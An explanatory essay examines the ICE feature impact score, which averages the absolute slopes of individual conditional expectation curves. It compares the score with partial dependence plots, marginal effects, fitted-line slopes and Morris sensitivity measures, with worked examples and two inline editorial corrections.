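# Averaging the absolute slopes of ICE curves into one feature-impact score, and what the score hides

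## ICE curves, their slopes and the case for a single number

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how a model's prediction for one observation changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. Analysts use these curves to study models that are too complicated to interpret directly, such as neural networks or forests of several hundred decision trees. A full plot has one curve per observation. Yeh and Ngo (2021), in *Bringing a Ruler Into the Black Box*, proposed condensing such a plot into one number per feature, called ICE feature impact. It is roughly the average steepness of all the curves, counting upward and downward slopes alike. Its usefulness depends on what the curves contain and which of their properties it preserves.

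### Building an ICE curve

A feature is a column in a table of data, such as a patient's age or the number of rooms in a house. A learning algorithm uses rows with known outcomes to produce a rule for estimating the outcome from the features. This rule is the fitted model, and its estimate for a row is the prediction. The model can be of any kind, as long as one can give it a row and get a prediction.

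Suppose the feature of interest is age. Take one patient's row and choose a list of ages, the grid, at which to calculate the curve; Yeh and Ngo use every distinct value that occurs in the data. Copy the row once for each age on the grid, overwriting the age and leaving every other entry alone. Yeh and Ngo call these copies phantom observations. One of them coincides with the real patient, and the rest are the same patient at ages the patient does not have. Run all the copies through the model, plot the predictions against age and join the dots: the line is that patient's ICE curve. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced the procedure. (Terminology varies a little. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, call the single line a "ceteris paribus" curve and keep "ICE" for the plot that collects many of them.)

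The partial dependence plot (PDP), which Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, is older than the ICE curve. At each grid value it shows the average prediction over all observations, so it is the average of the ICE curves. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe this as what the model would predict on average if a feature were "set to a specific value for everyone". An ICE curve shows the prediction for one patient instead. Both describe the model's predictions, not the effects of changing a feature in real patients. In the heart-disease data that Padmanabhan and colleagues use, higher maximum heart rates go with lower predicted risk. The model has learned an association, which doesn't imply that raising a patient's heart rate would help.

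### A flat average over steep curves

Averaging can wipe out an effect entirely. Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial function of three features, which makes a convenient test case because every slope is known in advance:

y = 0.2·x1 − 5·x2, plus a further 10·x2 when x3 is above zero

Each feature varies independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. When x3 is below zero, only the −5·x2 term is active, so raising x2 lowers y. When x3 is above zero, −5·x2 and 10·x2 combine to +5·x2, so raising x2 raises y at the same rate.

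Here the function itself is the model, and we take two observations. Observation A has x1 = 0.5 and x3 = 0.7, and observation B has x1 = −0.5 and x3 = −0.3. Their ICE curves for x2, on a grid of five values, are as follows.

| x2 | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Average (PDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4.9 | 4.9 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | −2.6 | 0 |
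| 1 | 5.1 | −5.1 | 0 |

A climbs by 10 across the range and B falls by 10, so the PDP is flat. It stays roughly flat with more observations, since x3 is above zero about half the time. The PDP for x3 is also flat because its ICE curves cancel out. Each curve is level on either side of zero, with a jump of 10·x2 in between, so an observation with x2 = 0.6 goes up by 6 and one with x2 = −0.6 comes down by 6. Only the ICE curves for x1 do not cancel, because they are all parallel lines with a slope of 0.2. The PDP for x1 is a line with the same slope.

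Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, calculated how this affects a feature ranking. They drew 10,000 ICE curves from the function, without noise, and measured the standard deviation of each PDP's height, which was 0.116 for x1, 0.010 for x3 and 0.003 for x2. By this measure, x1 is easily the most influential of the three features. Yet moving x1 across its whole range shifts any prediction by 0.4, while moving x2 across its range shifts every prediction by 10.

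The problem also appears when a model has to learn the function from noisy data. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 observations, added random noise and fitted a boosted-tree model, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Again, the PDP for x2 was nearly flat and the ICE curves were roughly straight lines going up or down.

Slopes cancel exactly only with an even split, which is improbable, but they cancel partially whenever there are some curves on each side. If x3 were above zero for three quarters of the observations, the PDP for x2 would have a slope of 2.5, which is half as steep as any single curve and has the wrong sign for a quarter of the observations.

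Predicted effects also nearly cancelled out in a clinical trial that Goldstein and colleagues reanalysed, which compared cognitive therapy with the antidepressant paroxetine in 156 patients. The PDP for treatment was flat, but for individual patients the model predicted differences of up to 3 points in either direction on the Hamilton scale, a standard rating of depressive symptoms. It generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried patients. To check that this was more than noise, Goldstein and colleagues hid the plot among 19 others made by refitting the model to artificial data in which the treatment effect was the same for everyone. They judged the real plot clearly identifiable. The same test on a model of wine quality gave only modest evidence of varying effects, so differing ICE curves do not prove that effects differ outside the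 model.

### Centred and derivative plots

ICE curves start at different heights because the observations differ in their other features, and this makes it hard to see which curves rise and which fall. A centred ICE plot removes the difference by subtracting from each curve its own value at a chosen point, usually the feature's lowest value, so that all the curves start from zero. Centred at x2 = −1, curve A becomes 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, and curve B becomes its mirror image below zero. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, suggests centring when a plot has too many lines to tell apart.

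Goldstein and colleagues applied centring to a random forest that predicts median house prices in Boston census tracts. The PDP for the average age of the homes was nearly flat, but the centred ICE curves spread apart, and the cumulative differences between tracts reached about 14% of the range of prices.

A derivative ICE plot shows the slopes of the ICE curves instead of their heights. On a grid, the slope is the change in prediction between two neighbouring values divided by the gap between those values. For A, the step from x2 = −1 to −0.5 gives (−2.4 + 4.9) / 0.5 = 5, and so does every other step. The derivative plot for x2 consists of two horizontal lines, at +5 and −5, with about half the observations on each. For x1 it is a single line at 0.2. Models built from decision trees produce jagged curves, and Goldstein and colleagues smooth each curve before they calculate its derivative.

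The derivative plot reveals interactions, where one feature's effect on the prediction depends on the value of another. If a feature does not interact with the others, the model has the form g(feature) + h(other features). The h term differs between observations but is constant along each ICE curve, so it drops out of the slope. Every curve then has the same slope, g′, at a given value of the feature.

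The converse also holds. If all observations have the same slope at each step of the grid, their curves rise or fall by the same amount and the vertical distance between any two never changes. Each curve is then a shared shape plus its own constant height, which is again g(feature) + h(everything else), so there is no interaction within the grid and the observations examined.

The backward argument holds only if the slopes are taken across the gaps or the curves have no jumps. For every observation, the derivative of the exact function with respect to x3 is zero everywhere except at the jump. Someone who looked only at those derivatives would conclude that x3 does not interact with any other feature, although it determines the direction of x2's effect.

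Goldstein and colleagues add a narrow panel below the derivative curves that shows the standard deviation of the derivatives at each value of the feature. In the exact function, the standard deviation is zero throughout for x1 and 5 throughout for x2, because the slopes for x2 are either 5 or −5 and average zero. In the boosted-tree model, the standard deviation for x3 peaks close to x3 = 0, and they call the stretch from −0.025 to 0.025 the "region of interaction". In the Boston data, the derivatives stay near zero until the average age of the homes reaches about 60, then spread out in both directions.

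The panel therefore already summarises part of the plot as numbers, one for each value of the feature. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) point out in *REPID* that the panel does not show which other feature is responsible for the spread, and that ICE curves do not measure how strong the interaction is with any particular feature. Colouring the curves by another feature can help identify the one responsible, but the analyst has to think of which feature to use. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the Boston curves by number of rooms and found that predicted price tended to rise with age in tracts with larger homes and to fall in tracts with smaller ones.

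### Why Yeh and Ngo wanted a number

Yeh and Ngo accept that plots are intuitive and informative, but object to relying on them for practical reasons. It is hard to tell by eye which of two features moves the predictions more, let alone by how much. A readable ICE plot also has room for only some of the observations, and the ones left out may include outliers or places where the model has extrapolated badly. Finally, somebody has to look at every plot, which is tedious with a hundred features and infeasible with the millions that Yeh and Ngo mention.

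Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against ICE plots for large numbers of patients, because the overlapping lines become unreadable. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) has an example in which the ICE curves for one feature are parabolas, some opening upwards and some downwards, that nearly cancel out when averaged. It calls this the "spaghetti plot" problem, because the plot shows the effect that the average hides but not what sort of function produced it. Palar and colleagues work in aerospace design, where software has to rank variables automatically, and they regard the lack of a standard numerical summary as the main obstacle to using ICE curves there.

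A single number computed from the slopes of all the curves would help with each of these difficulties, though to differing degrees. It certainly allows exact comparison. It can also use every observation, although Yeh and Ngo's own procedure for building the curves samples from the data when there are very many rows. To deal with scale, they keep the plots but use the score to rank the features, so that an analyst inspects only the plots of the highest-ranked ones. This part of the case would be the weakest if the ranking were poor, because nobody will look at a revealing plot for a feature ranked 400th.

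*[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "A poor ranking would undo that plan, since nobody will look at a revealing plot that the score has put in 400th place."]*

The number also has to be computed from the individual curves, because opposite slopes cancel in the PDP. That cancellation is why x2 came last in the ranking above. Averaging the signed slopes of the individual curves fails in the same way, because +5 and −5 average to zero. Averaging the absolute slopes gives 5 for x2 and 0.2 for x1, which ranks them correctly but no longer shows the direction of the effect.

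### Impact is not importance

In the score's name, "impact" means the effect a feature has on the outcome by itself. Parr, Wilson and Hamrick (2020), in *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance*, distinguish this from importance, which is how much the feature contributes to a model's accuracy. They argue that practitioners routinely read importance as impact, and may have made business and medical decisions on that basis.

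Yeh and Ngo keep the distinction but define impact as a feature's effect on a given model's predictions, so even a badly fitted model has well-defined ICE feature impacts. Parr and colleagues would not accept those impacts as a measure of what drives house prices. They want the effect on the real outcome, and they estimate it from the data without using a fitted model's predictions, because different models give different answers. They ran SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features, on four models of the same Boston data, and the rankings disagreed even about the top two features.

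Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the separation precise by asking when a feature counts as irrelevant. It is irrelevant in the functional sense if changing it never changes the model's output, and in the risk-based sense if the best model without it has the same expected error as the best model with it. A feature can easily be irrelevant in the risk-based sense but not in the functional sense. If the three-variable data had a fourth column that exactly copied x2, and the fitted model used only the original, changing x2 would still move every prediction steeply. But a model refitted without x2 could use the copy and lose no accuracy.

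Yeh and Ngo found a large gap between ICE feature impact and feature importance in a random forest trained on records of 858 patients to predict cervical biopsy results. They rescaled each measure so that its scores over all features summed to 100. Age scored 17.8 on the forest's built-in importance measure and 3.4 on ICE feature impact. A history of molluscum contagiosum, a viral skin infection, scored 0.1 on built-in importance and 9.8 on impact. Over all the features, impact had a correlation of 0.36 with the built-in measure and 0.35 with permutation importance, the loss of accuracy after shuffling one feature's values among the observations.

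Yeh and Ngo take the low correlations with importance as a sign that their score adds something new. The correlations do show that it measures something different, but a meaningless score would also correlate poorly with importance. Their explanation for the skin infection's high impact is not reassuring either. They trace it to patients whose missing entries had been filled in with the average, a value no patient can have for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

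Software adds to the confusion over names. DataRobot, a commercial modelling platform, has a measure called "Feature Impact". According to its documentation page *Feature Impact*, the default version is a permutation score for the model the platform recommends. It shuffles a column and records the drop in accuracy, which is importance in Parr and colleagues' terms. The same screen offers a SHAP version, which measures the average effect on predictions and so is closer to impact in Yeh and Ngo's sense. Two charts headed "Feature Impact" can therefore rank the same features differently without either being wrong, and comparing them with ICE feature impact requires knowing which method produced them.

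## How the score is calculated

Yeh and Ngo calculate the score for one feature as follows.

1. Calculate an ICE curve for every observation, with all the feature's distinct values as the grid.
2. Take the slope of each curve between every two neighbouring grid values.
3. Remove the minus signs from these slopes.
4. Average them over all steps of the grid and all observations.
5. Multiply the average by the feature's standard deviation.

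In symbols:

ICE feature impact = σ / (n·(m − 1)) × Σᵢ Σₖ |(ŷᵢ[k] − ŷᵢ[k − 1]) / (x[k] − x[k − 1])|

Here n is the number of observations, m is the number of grid values, and σ is the standard deviation of the feature. The k-th grid value is x[k], and ŷᵢ[k] is the prediction for observation i with the feature set to x[k]. The sum over i runs from 1 to n, and the sum over k starts at 2 because the lowest grid value has no neighbour below it. Each curve therefore has m − 1 slopes, and dividing the double sum by n·(m − 1) gives an average.

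### The grid and the number of predictions

Scoring one feature takes n × m predictions. A yes-or-no feature needs only 2n, because m is 2. If a measurement never repeats, m equals n and the score takes n² predictions, which is 736,164 for 858 patients and ten billion for 100,000 rows. For large datasets, Yeh and Ngo sample equally from each quantile of a continuous feature (each slice of its distribution), or from each value of a categorical one, so that the sample still covers the whole range.

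A coarser grid also reduces computation. *Generating Feature Impact from Individual Conditional Expectation Plots* (Gerelt-Od, Kho and colleagues), an earlier version of Yeh and Ngo's work, suggests using a fixed number of evenly spaced values from the feature's minimum to its maximum. This method, called l-ICE for "linear ICE", needs only those two endpoints to set the grid, which avoids listing every distinct value in a table with billions of rows.

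Standard software makes another choice. By default, scikit-learn's *partial_dependence* function uses 100 equally spaced points between the 5th and the 95th percentile, or the distinct values if there are fewer than 100. An analyst who computed the score from those curves would need at most 85,800 predictions per feature for the 858 patients, but would never look at the outer tenth of the data. Suppose a model's predictions respond to income only among the richest 3%. The score would be zero on the scikit-learn grid and positive on either of the others. So two people can apply the formula correctly to the same model and report different numbers, and a published score should come with its grid. (Spacing matters as well as range, most of all when neighbouring values lie very close together.)

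The score is also meaningful only if differences between feature values are meaningful. An analyst could code blood groups as 1 to 4 and get a score, but assigning the codes differently would change which groups are neighbours, and so change the score.

### A worked example

Suppose three people, A, B and C, have feature values of 0, 1 and 2. The grid is then 0, 1, 2, and the model makes nine predictions.

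| Person | Own value | Prediction at 0 | Prediction at 1 | Prediction at 2 | Slopes | Absolute slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 3, −3 | 3, 3 |

The six absolute slopes add up to 12, so their average is 2. The feature values 0, 1 and 2 lie −1, 0 and 1 from their mean. The squares of those deviations sum to 2, and dividing by n − 1 gives a variance of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is 2 × 1 = 2. (Some software divides by n instead, which would give a standard deviation of 0.82 and a score of 1.63. With hundreds of observations the difference is negligible.)

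Multiplying by the standard deviation makes the score independent of the feature's units. If we recorded the same feature in units twice as large, the grid would become 0, 0.5, 1. Every slope would double, their average would rise to 4, the standard deviation would fall to 0.5, and the score would still be 2. The score is in the units of the prediction. In the cervical data, the score for age before any rescaling is 0.08, so the predicted probability of a positive biopsy changes by about 8 percentage points per standard deviation of age, averaged over all curves and ignoring direction.

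Scaling by the standard deviation lowers the scores of rare yes-or-no features. If a share p of patients has the feature, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half the patients have it and about 0.1 when one in a hundred does. A diagnosis that raises every patient's predicted risk by 0.4 would score 0.2 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. This is reasonable for describing how much a feature moves predictions across a population, but it makes the score a poor guide to how much a rare diagnosis matters to someone who receives it.

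### Linear models and their coefficients

A linear regression has the form ŷ = a + b·x + (terms for the other features). When x moves from one grid value to the next, the other terms stay fixed and the prediction changes by b times the gap, which gives a slope of b. This is true for every step and observation on any grid, so the mean absolute slope is |b| and the score is |b|·σ.

Yeh and Ngo write that for linear regression the scores are "exactly the absolute value of the linear regression coefficients". This is true only if σ is 1, as it is when the analyst has standardised the features. Suppose a model of house prices, in thousands of dollars, adds 0.5 for each square metre of floor and 10 for each bathroom. If the standard deviation is 60 for floor area and 0.8 for the number of bathrooms, the scores are 30 and 8. The raw coefficients put bathrooms far ahead only because one bathroom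 is a much bigger step than one square metre, so the scaled scores are better for ranking features.

To test how far the analogy holds, Yeh and Ngo also fitted two models that convert a linear function of the features into a classification: logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary. They correlated the absolute coefficients across features with the score, and with a weighted version of the score that counts slopes near an observation's own value more heavily.

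| Model | Correlation, basic score | Correlation, weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Linear SVM | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The top row confirms that the code works, because its values follow from the algebra once the features are standardised. Weighting cannot change them, since a weighted average of identical slopes is the same slope.

Logistic regression adds up its terms as linear regression does, but the sum is the log odds of the outcome, which the model converts into a probability p. For a feature with coefficient b, the slope of p is b·p·(1 − p). This slope is a quarter of b when p is 0.5 and less than a twentieth of b when p is 0.95, because a probability close to 1 can't rise much further.

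Suppose a patient's log odds are zero when the feature is 0, and the grid is −1, 0, 1. With a coefficient of 1, the predicted probabilities are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, and the mean absolute slope is 0.23. With a coefficient of 4, they are 0.02, 0.50 and 0.98, and the mean absolute slope is 0.48. Quadrupling the coefficient only about doubles the slope. The correlation falls below 1 because this shrinkage differs between features, as each feature's grid produces a different set of probabilities.

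The result therefore depends heavily on which model output is used. A logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale, so the correlation there would be exactly 1. It would also be 1 for a linear SVM's decision score, which measures which side of the boundary an observation falls on and how far from it. Correlations of 0.73 and 0.90 suggest that Yeh and Ngo used probabilities or predicted classes instead. By default, scikit-learn uses probabilities, or the decision score if the classifier doesn't provide them, so an analyst who keeps the default may get different kinds of output for different models.

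Yeh and Ngo call these correlations strong and conclude that the score can be read like a linear coefficient. I think 0.73 is weak support for that. Its square is 0.53, so the scores account for only about half of the variation in the coefficients, even though the model is one transformation away from linear. The score can differ from the coefficients without being wrong, because a logistic coefficient describes log odds, and somebody who cares about probabilities may well prefer the slope of the probability. But then the score is useful in its own right, and the coefficients do little to validate it. A random forest has no coefficients to compare the score with.

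*[Correction: "I think 0.73 is weak support for that" should read "A correlation of 0.73 is weak support for that."]*

### When the curves bend

Besides ranking features, a coefficient gives the change in the prediction for a step of any size from any starting point, so a step of two standard deviations changes the prediction twice as much as a step of one. The mean absolute slope doesn't do this when the curve bends. Suppose person A's predictions are 10, 12 and 14, and another person's are 10, 14 and 14. Both curves have a mean absolute slope of 2, and each unit of the feature adds 2 to A's prediction. For the other person, the first unit adds 4 and the second adds nothing, so neither step changes the prediction by 2.

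In the slides for their conference talk, Yeh and Ngo extend the coefficient analogy to "any black-box model", but in their paper they limit the close reading to features with low non-linearity, which they measure by how much the slopes vary along each curve. Many features in their own results don't meet that condition. The highest-scoring feature in the cervical data, age at first sexual intercourse, has a score of 0.38 and a non-linearity of 1.63, on the same scale. Its slopes vary far more than their average size, as happens when a few steps are very steep and the rest almost flat. Non-linearity exceeds the score for ten of the 32 features, and all ten are ages, counts, amounts or durations, for which it would be natural to describe an effect "per standard deviation".

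### One slope per observation

The average marginal effect, used in econometrics, also reduces slopes to one number. It takes the derivative of the prediction at each observation's actual feature values and averages these derivatives with their signs kept. On an ICE plot, each derivative is the slope of one curve at that observation's actual value of the feature. SLDS LMU's *Interpretable Machine Learning* lecture slides place the average marginal effect at the end of a sequence from individual curves to the PDP to a single value per feature.

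For a linear model without interactions, the result is again the coefficient, as *FormulaCompiler.jl and Margins.jl* (2026), a paper on software for such calculations, points out. In logistic regression and similar models, the result depends on where one takes the derivative. A common shortcut is to take it once, at the average value of every feature. *NIMO* (2025) does this for a neural network built around a linear component, designed so that the shortcut recovers the linear coefficient. It warns, however, that the shortcut may miss a feature's relevance in highly non-linear functions. For example, if y = x² and x averages zero, the slope at the average is zero even though x completely determines the prediction.

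Averaging signed slopes can hide a curve's shape, even when the average is taken over real observations. University of Virginia Library's *A Beginner's Guide to Marginal Effects* uses the example of the fitted curve y = 2.25 + 2.98x − 0.51x², whose slope is 2.98 − 1.02x. The first six observations have slopes between 2.4 and 7.2, but the average over the whole data set is −0.47. The curve rises until x is about 2.9 and then falls, which the small negative average doesn't show.

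Derivatives at observed values have another weakness when a curve levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although the prediction is 1 and would be 0 if x were 0. They consider this a basic failing in a method meant to explain predictions, because a feature should get some of the credit if changing it alone changes the prediction.

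Now suppose that 95 of 100 patients have x = 2 and the other five have x = 0. The average marginal effect is (95 × 0 + 5 × 1) / 100 = 0.05. The ICE grid contains the values 0 and 2, and every patient's curve rises by 1 over that gap of 2, so the mean absolute slope is 0.5, ten times as large. Both numbers are correct. A small change in x would not change the predictions for 95 of the patients, so the 0.05 is more useful to someone planning small changes. The 0.5 shows that the model relies on x over the range in the data. However, the five patients at zero affect the grid as much as the other 95, because the grid includes each distinct value once, however many patients have it.

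Because the score uses slopes along the whole curve, it is zero for a feature that varies in the data only when every curve is flat across the grid points. If any observation's prediction differs between two grid values, at least one step between them has a nonzero slope, and taking absolute values prevents other slopes from canceling it. The average marginal effect can be zero even when the curves are not flat. Random forest predictions move in jumps, so their exact derivative is zero at almost every observation for every feature, and an analyst has to smooth the curves or measure the change over a finite step.

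The average marginal effect requires little computation. It approximates the derivative with two predictions per observation, one on either side of the actual value. For 858 patients, that is 1,716 predictions, compared with up to 736,164 for the full set of curves. Because it stays close to the observed data, it also avoids most of the unrealistic inputs that a full grid can create.

### One straight line per curve

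A third approach fits a straight line to each ICE curve by least squares and keeps the line's slope. In the forum thread *How should ICE slopes be computed for local marginal effects*, an analyst describes doing this with curves of five grid points each while trying to map how the effects of demographic indicators differ between UK neighbourhoods.

For the saturating function above, on the grid 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, the fitted line has a slope of 0.5, so it captures the effect that the derivative at x = 2 misses. But it fails on curves that reverse direction. With three evenly spaced points, the least-squares slope is the last prediction minus the first, divided by the distance between them. The middle prediction has no influence, so Person C's line would be level whether that prediction were 13 or 1,300.

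The three approaches give quite different answers for the same three people.

| Person | Mean absolute slope | Slope at own value | Slope of fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | −0.67 | 0.33 |

C's own value is at the end of the grid, so its slope there comes from the last step. The two signed averages differ even in sign, entirely because of C. Averaging the absolute slopes instead would give 2 and 1, so the score from the fitted lines would still be half the score from the individual steps.

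Fitting a straight line to an ICE curve ignores the curve's turns, which can help when the turns are noise. For example, a curve that runs 10, 11, 10, 11, 10 over feature values one unit apart has a mean absolute slope of 1 and a fitted slope of 0. The fitted slope is more sensible if the zigzag is an accident of how a random forest split its training data, but it misses the zigzag if that is a real pattern in the model's behaviour.

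The analyst in *How should ICE slopes be computed for local marginal effects* came to distrust the fitted lines because they can hide changes of sign and curvature, which ICE curves are meant to show. The thread ends with two ways to take the slope at each neighbourhood's actual value instead. One uses the derivative function in Goldstein and colleagues' software, and the other takes differences between adjacent points on a 50-point grid. This makes sense for a map because each place needs a slope that applies to its present circumstances.

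## What taking absolute values keeps and loses

For x2 in the three-variable function, the signed mean slope is about 0 but the mean absolute slope is 5, because removing the minus signs stops opposite slopes from cancelling out. The same applies to x3. Each of its curves has a jump of 10·x2, and on an evenly spaced grid from −1 to 1, that jump adds half its height to the curve's mean absolute slope, whether it goes up or down. The average over all observations is 2.5. The mean absolute slopes therefore rank x2 first (5), x3 second (2.5) and x1 last (0.2), whereas the PDPs put x1 far ahead of the other two.

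Taking absolute values discards the sign of each slope. The score for x2 would be the same if x2 raised the output by 5 per unit for every observation, or if it lowered the output by 5 per unit for every observation.

### The same step in sensitivity analysis

Researchers in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a simulation's output responds to its inputs, encountered cancellation long before ICE curves were introduced. Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, proposed a way to find the important inputs with few simulation runs. The method starts by running the simulation at a random setting of all the inputs. It then changes one input at a time by a fixed step, keeping the earlier changes, and reruns the simulation after each change until every input has moved once. With k inputs, this takes k + 1 runs and gives one "elementary effect" per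 input, the change in output divided by the step size. An elementary effect is the slope of one ICE curve between two fairly distant values of that input. Analysts typically repeat the procedure from 10 to 50 random starting points, and Morris summarised each input's effects by their mean, μ, and their standard deviation.

According to Morris, one advantage of the design is that it doesn't assume the output always moves in the same direction as an input increases. But μ is unreliable without that assumption. An influential input can have a μ close to zero if its positive and negative effects cancel, and then only the standard deviation shows that the input matters.

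Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, averaged the absolute values of the elementary effects instead and called the result μ*. They wanted a single number because their simulation had 56 inputs and five outputs, and reading a graph of means against standard deviations for every output was impractical. The simulation tracked dimethylsulphide, a gas from ocean plankton that may affect cloud formation, and each run took one to five minutes. With 570 runs, rain intensity had the highest or second-highest μ* for every output. As a check, they used a more computationally demanding method on the 14 inputs that ranked lowest overall, and estimated that together these produced less than 1% of the variation in each output.

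Yeh and Ngo cite neither of these papers, but their mean absolute slope is nearly the same quantity as μ*. One difference is that Morris's design draws every input independently from its range, while an ICE curve takes the other features' values from a real observation. The scaling also differs. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), which uses μ* to rank seven inputs of a physiology simulator, measures each step as a fraction of the input's range. This is equivalent to multiplying the slope by the range, whereas Yeh and Ngo multiply it by the standard deviation. For evenly spread features, the range is always about 3.5 standard deviations, so both scalings give the same ranking. The rankings can differ when a feature has a few extreme values, because these increase the range much more than the standard deviation.

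Campolongo and colleagues acknowledge that losing the sign is a drawback, and they recover it by reading μ and μ* together, which takes no extra runs. If both are high, the effects all have the same sign. If μ is low and μ* is high, the effects have different signs. Yeh and Ngo similarly suggest comparing the score with the formula's value without the absolute value, but they don't report that second value for the cervical data. In their tables, age at first sexual intercourse has the largest score, but a reader cannot tell whether the model predicts more risk when that age is lower or higher.

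### Where the absolute value goes

When μ is low and μ* is high, Campolongo and colleagues conclude that the sign of the effect depends on the values of the other inputs. This is true of x2, whose direction depends on x3, but it is false for one of their own test cases. The g-function, a standard benchmark, multiplies together one term for each input:

gᵢ = (|4xᵢ − 2| + aᵢ) / (1 + aᵢ)

Each input runs from 0 to 1, and the constant aᵢ, which is never negative, sets how much the input matters. The term falls until xᵢ reaches 0.5 and then rises, in the shape of a V. Because no term is negative, the other inputs can change how steep the V is but can't turn it upside down, so the sign of the effect depends only on xᵢ. In their test with 12 inputs, μ was close to zero for most of them because the falling half of each V cancelled the rising half.

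Slopes can cancel along a curve as well as between curves, and which of these happens depends on when you take the absolute value. The three people from the earlier worked example show both kinds of cancellation, with slopes of 2 and 2 for A, −1 and −1 for B, and 3 and −3 for C.

- If we take absolute values before averaging anything, the result is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 3) / 6 = 2. This is the mean absolute slope.
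- If we average along each curve first, the curves' averages are 2, −1 and 0. The mean of their absolute values is (2 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1.
- If we average everything first, the signed mean slope is (2 + 2 − 1 − 1 + 3 − 3) / 6 = 1/3, which is also its absolute value.

The results always come in this order, from largest to smallest, although they can be equal. The reason is the triangle inequality, by which the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. Write sᵢₖ for the slope of person i's curve at step k, and let each curve have K steps. For every person,

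|sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢK| ≤ |sᵢ₁| + |sᵢ₂| + … + |sᵢK|

If we divide both sides by K and average over people, we find that the mean of the absolute values of the curves' average slopes is at most the mean absolute slope. The same inequality applies to the curves' average slopes, so the absolute value of their sum is at most the sum of their absolute values. The absolute value of the overall mean slope therefore can't exceed the mean of the absolute values of the curves' average slopes.

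The drop from 2 to 1 comes entirely from cancellation within C's curve, which rises and then falls back. A drop at this stage occurs only if at least one curve has both upward and downward steps. The drop from 1 to 1/3 comes from cancellation between A and B, whose curves go in opposite directions overall.

We can also average the slopes across people at each step before taking absolute values, which gives the mean absolute slope of the PDP. For A, B and C, the PDP's slopes are 4/3 and −2/3, and their absolute values average 1. This equals the value for the individual curves only by coincidence. The results of the four calculations differ more clearly for some simpler sets of curves, all on the grid −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1.

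| Curves | Absolute values taken first | After averaging along each curve | After averaging across people | After averaging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| x for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x for half, −x for half | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x² for everyone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x² for half, −x² for half | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The curve x² has slopes of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on this grid. Their absolute values average 1, and the slopes themselves average 0. An equal mix of the curves x and −x gives the same two numbers, so comparing only the score with its signed version, as both papers advise, can't distinguish the two cases. The feature has the same effect on everybody in the parabola case, with no interaction, while its effect in the mixture depends entirely on the person. Taking the absolute value of each curve's average slope, then averaging across curves,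 distinguishes them because the result is 0 for the parabola and 1 for the mixture.

That value has its own limitation in the last row, where half of the parabolas open downwards. Every curve ends where it began, so every curve's average slope is zero and the value doesn't show that people differ. Only the PDP distinguishes this row from the one above it. Two extra averages therefore tell an analyst quite a lot, and both come from slopes the analyst has already calculated.

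Yeh and Ngo write that their score "captures heterogeneity", meaning differences between observations, by taking absolute values. But the score is 1 in each of the last four rows of the table, whether or not people differ. Taking absolute values only keeps disagreement from lowering the score. The score still doesn't show whether people disagree, which is presumably why they also provide a separate heterogeneity measure.

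Even the mean absolute slope allows some cancellation, because rises and falls between two neighbouring grid values offset each other before the absolute value is taken. For a g-function input with aᵢ = 0, when the product of the other terms is 1, the true slope is −4 on the left of the V and +4 on the right. With four levels per input, the preferred step in Morris's design is two thirds of the range. Moving from 0 to 2/3 takes the output from 2 down to 2/3, a slope of −2, and moving from 1/3 to 1 gives +2. So μ* would be 2, although the mean absolute derivative is 4. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) list this as one of the main weaknesses of Morris's method in their survey *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, since the method cannot properly register effects over distances much smaller than the step. Yeh and Ngo's grid of every observed value is usually fine enough to avoid the problem,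 but a grid of five or ten points may not be.

### Separating the rises from the falls

Let A be the mean absolute slope and M the signed mean slope. Together they say exactly how much of the score comes from upward slopes and how much from downward ones. Split each slope s into a positive part, which is s if the slope is upward and 0 otherwise, and a negative part, which is the size of s if the slope is downward and 0 otherwise. The absolute value is the sum of the two parts, and the slope itself is the positive part minus the negative part. Averaging over all slopes, and writing P and N for the average parts, gives

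A = P + N and M = P − N

Adding the equations and halving gives P, and subtracting them and halving gives N:

P = (A + M) / 2 and N = (A − M) / 2

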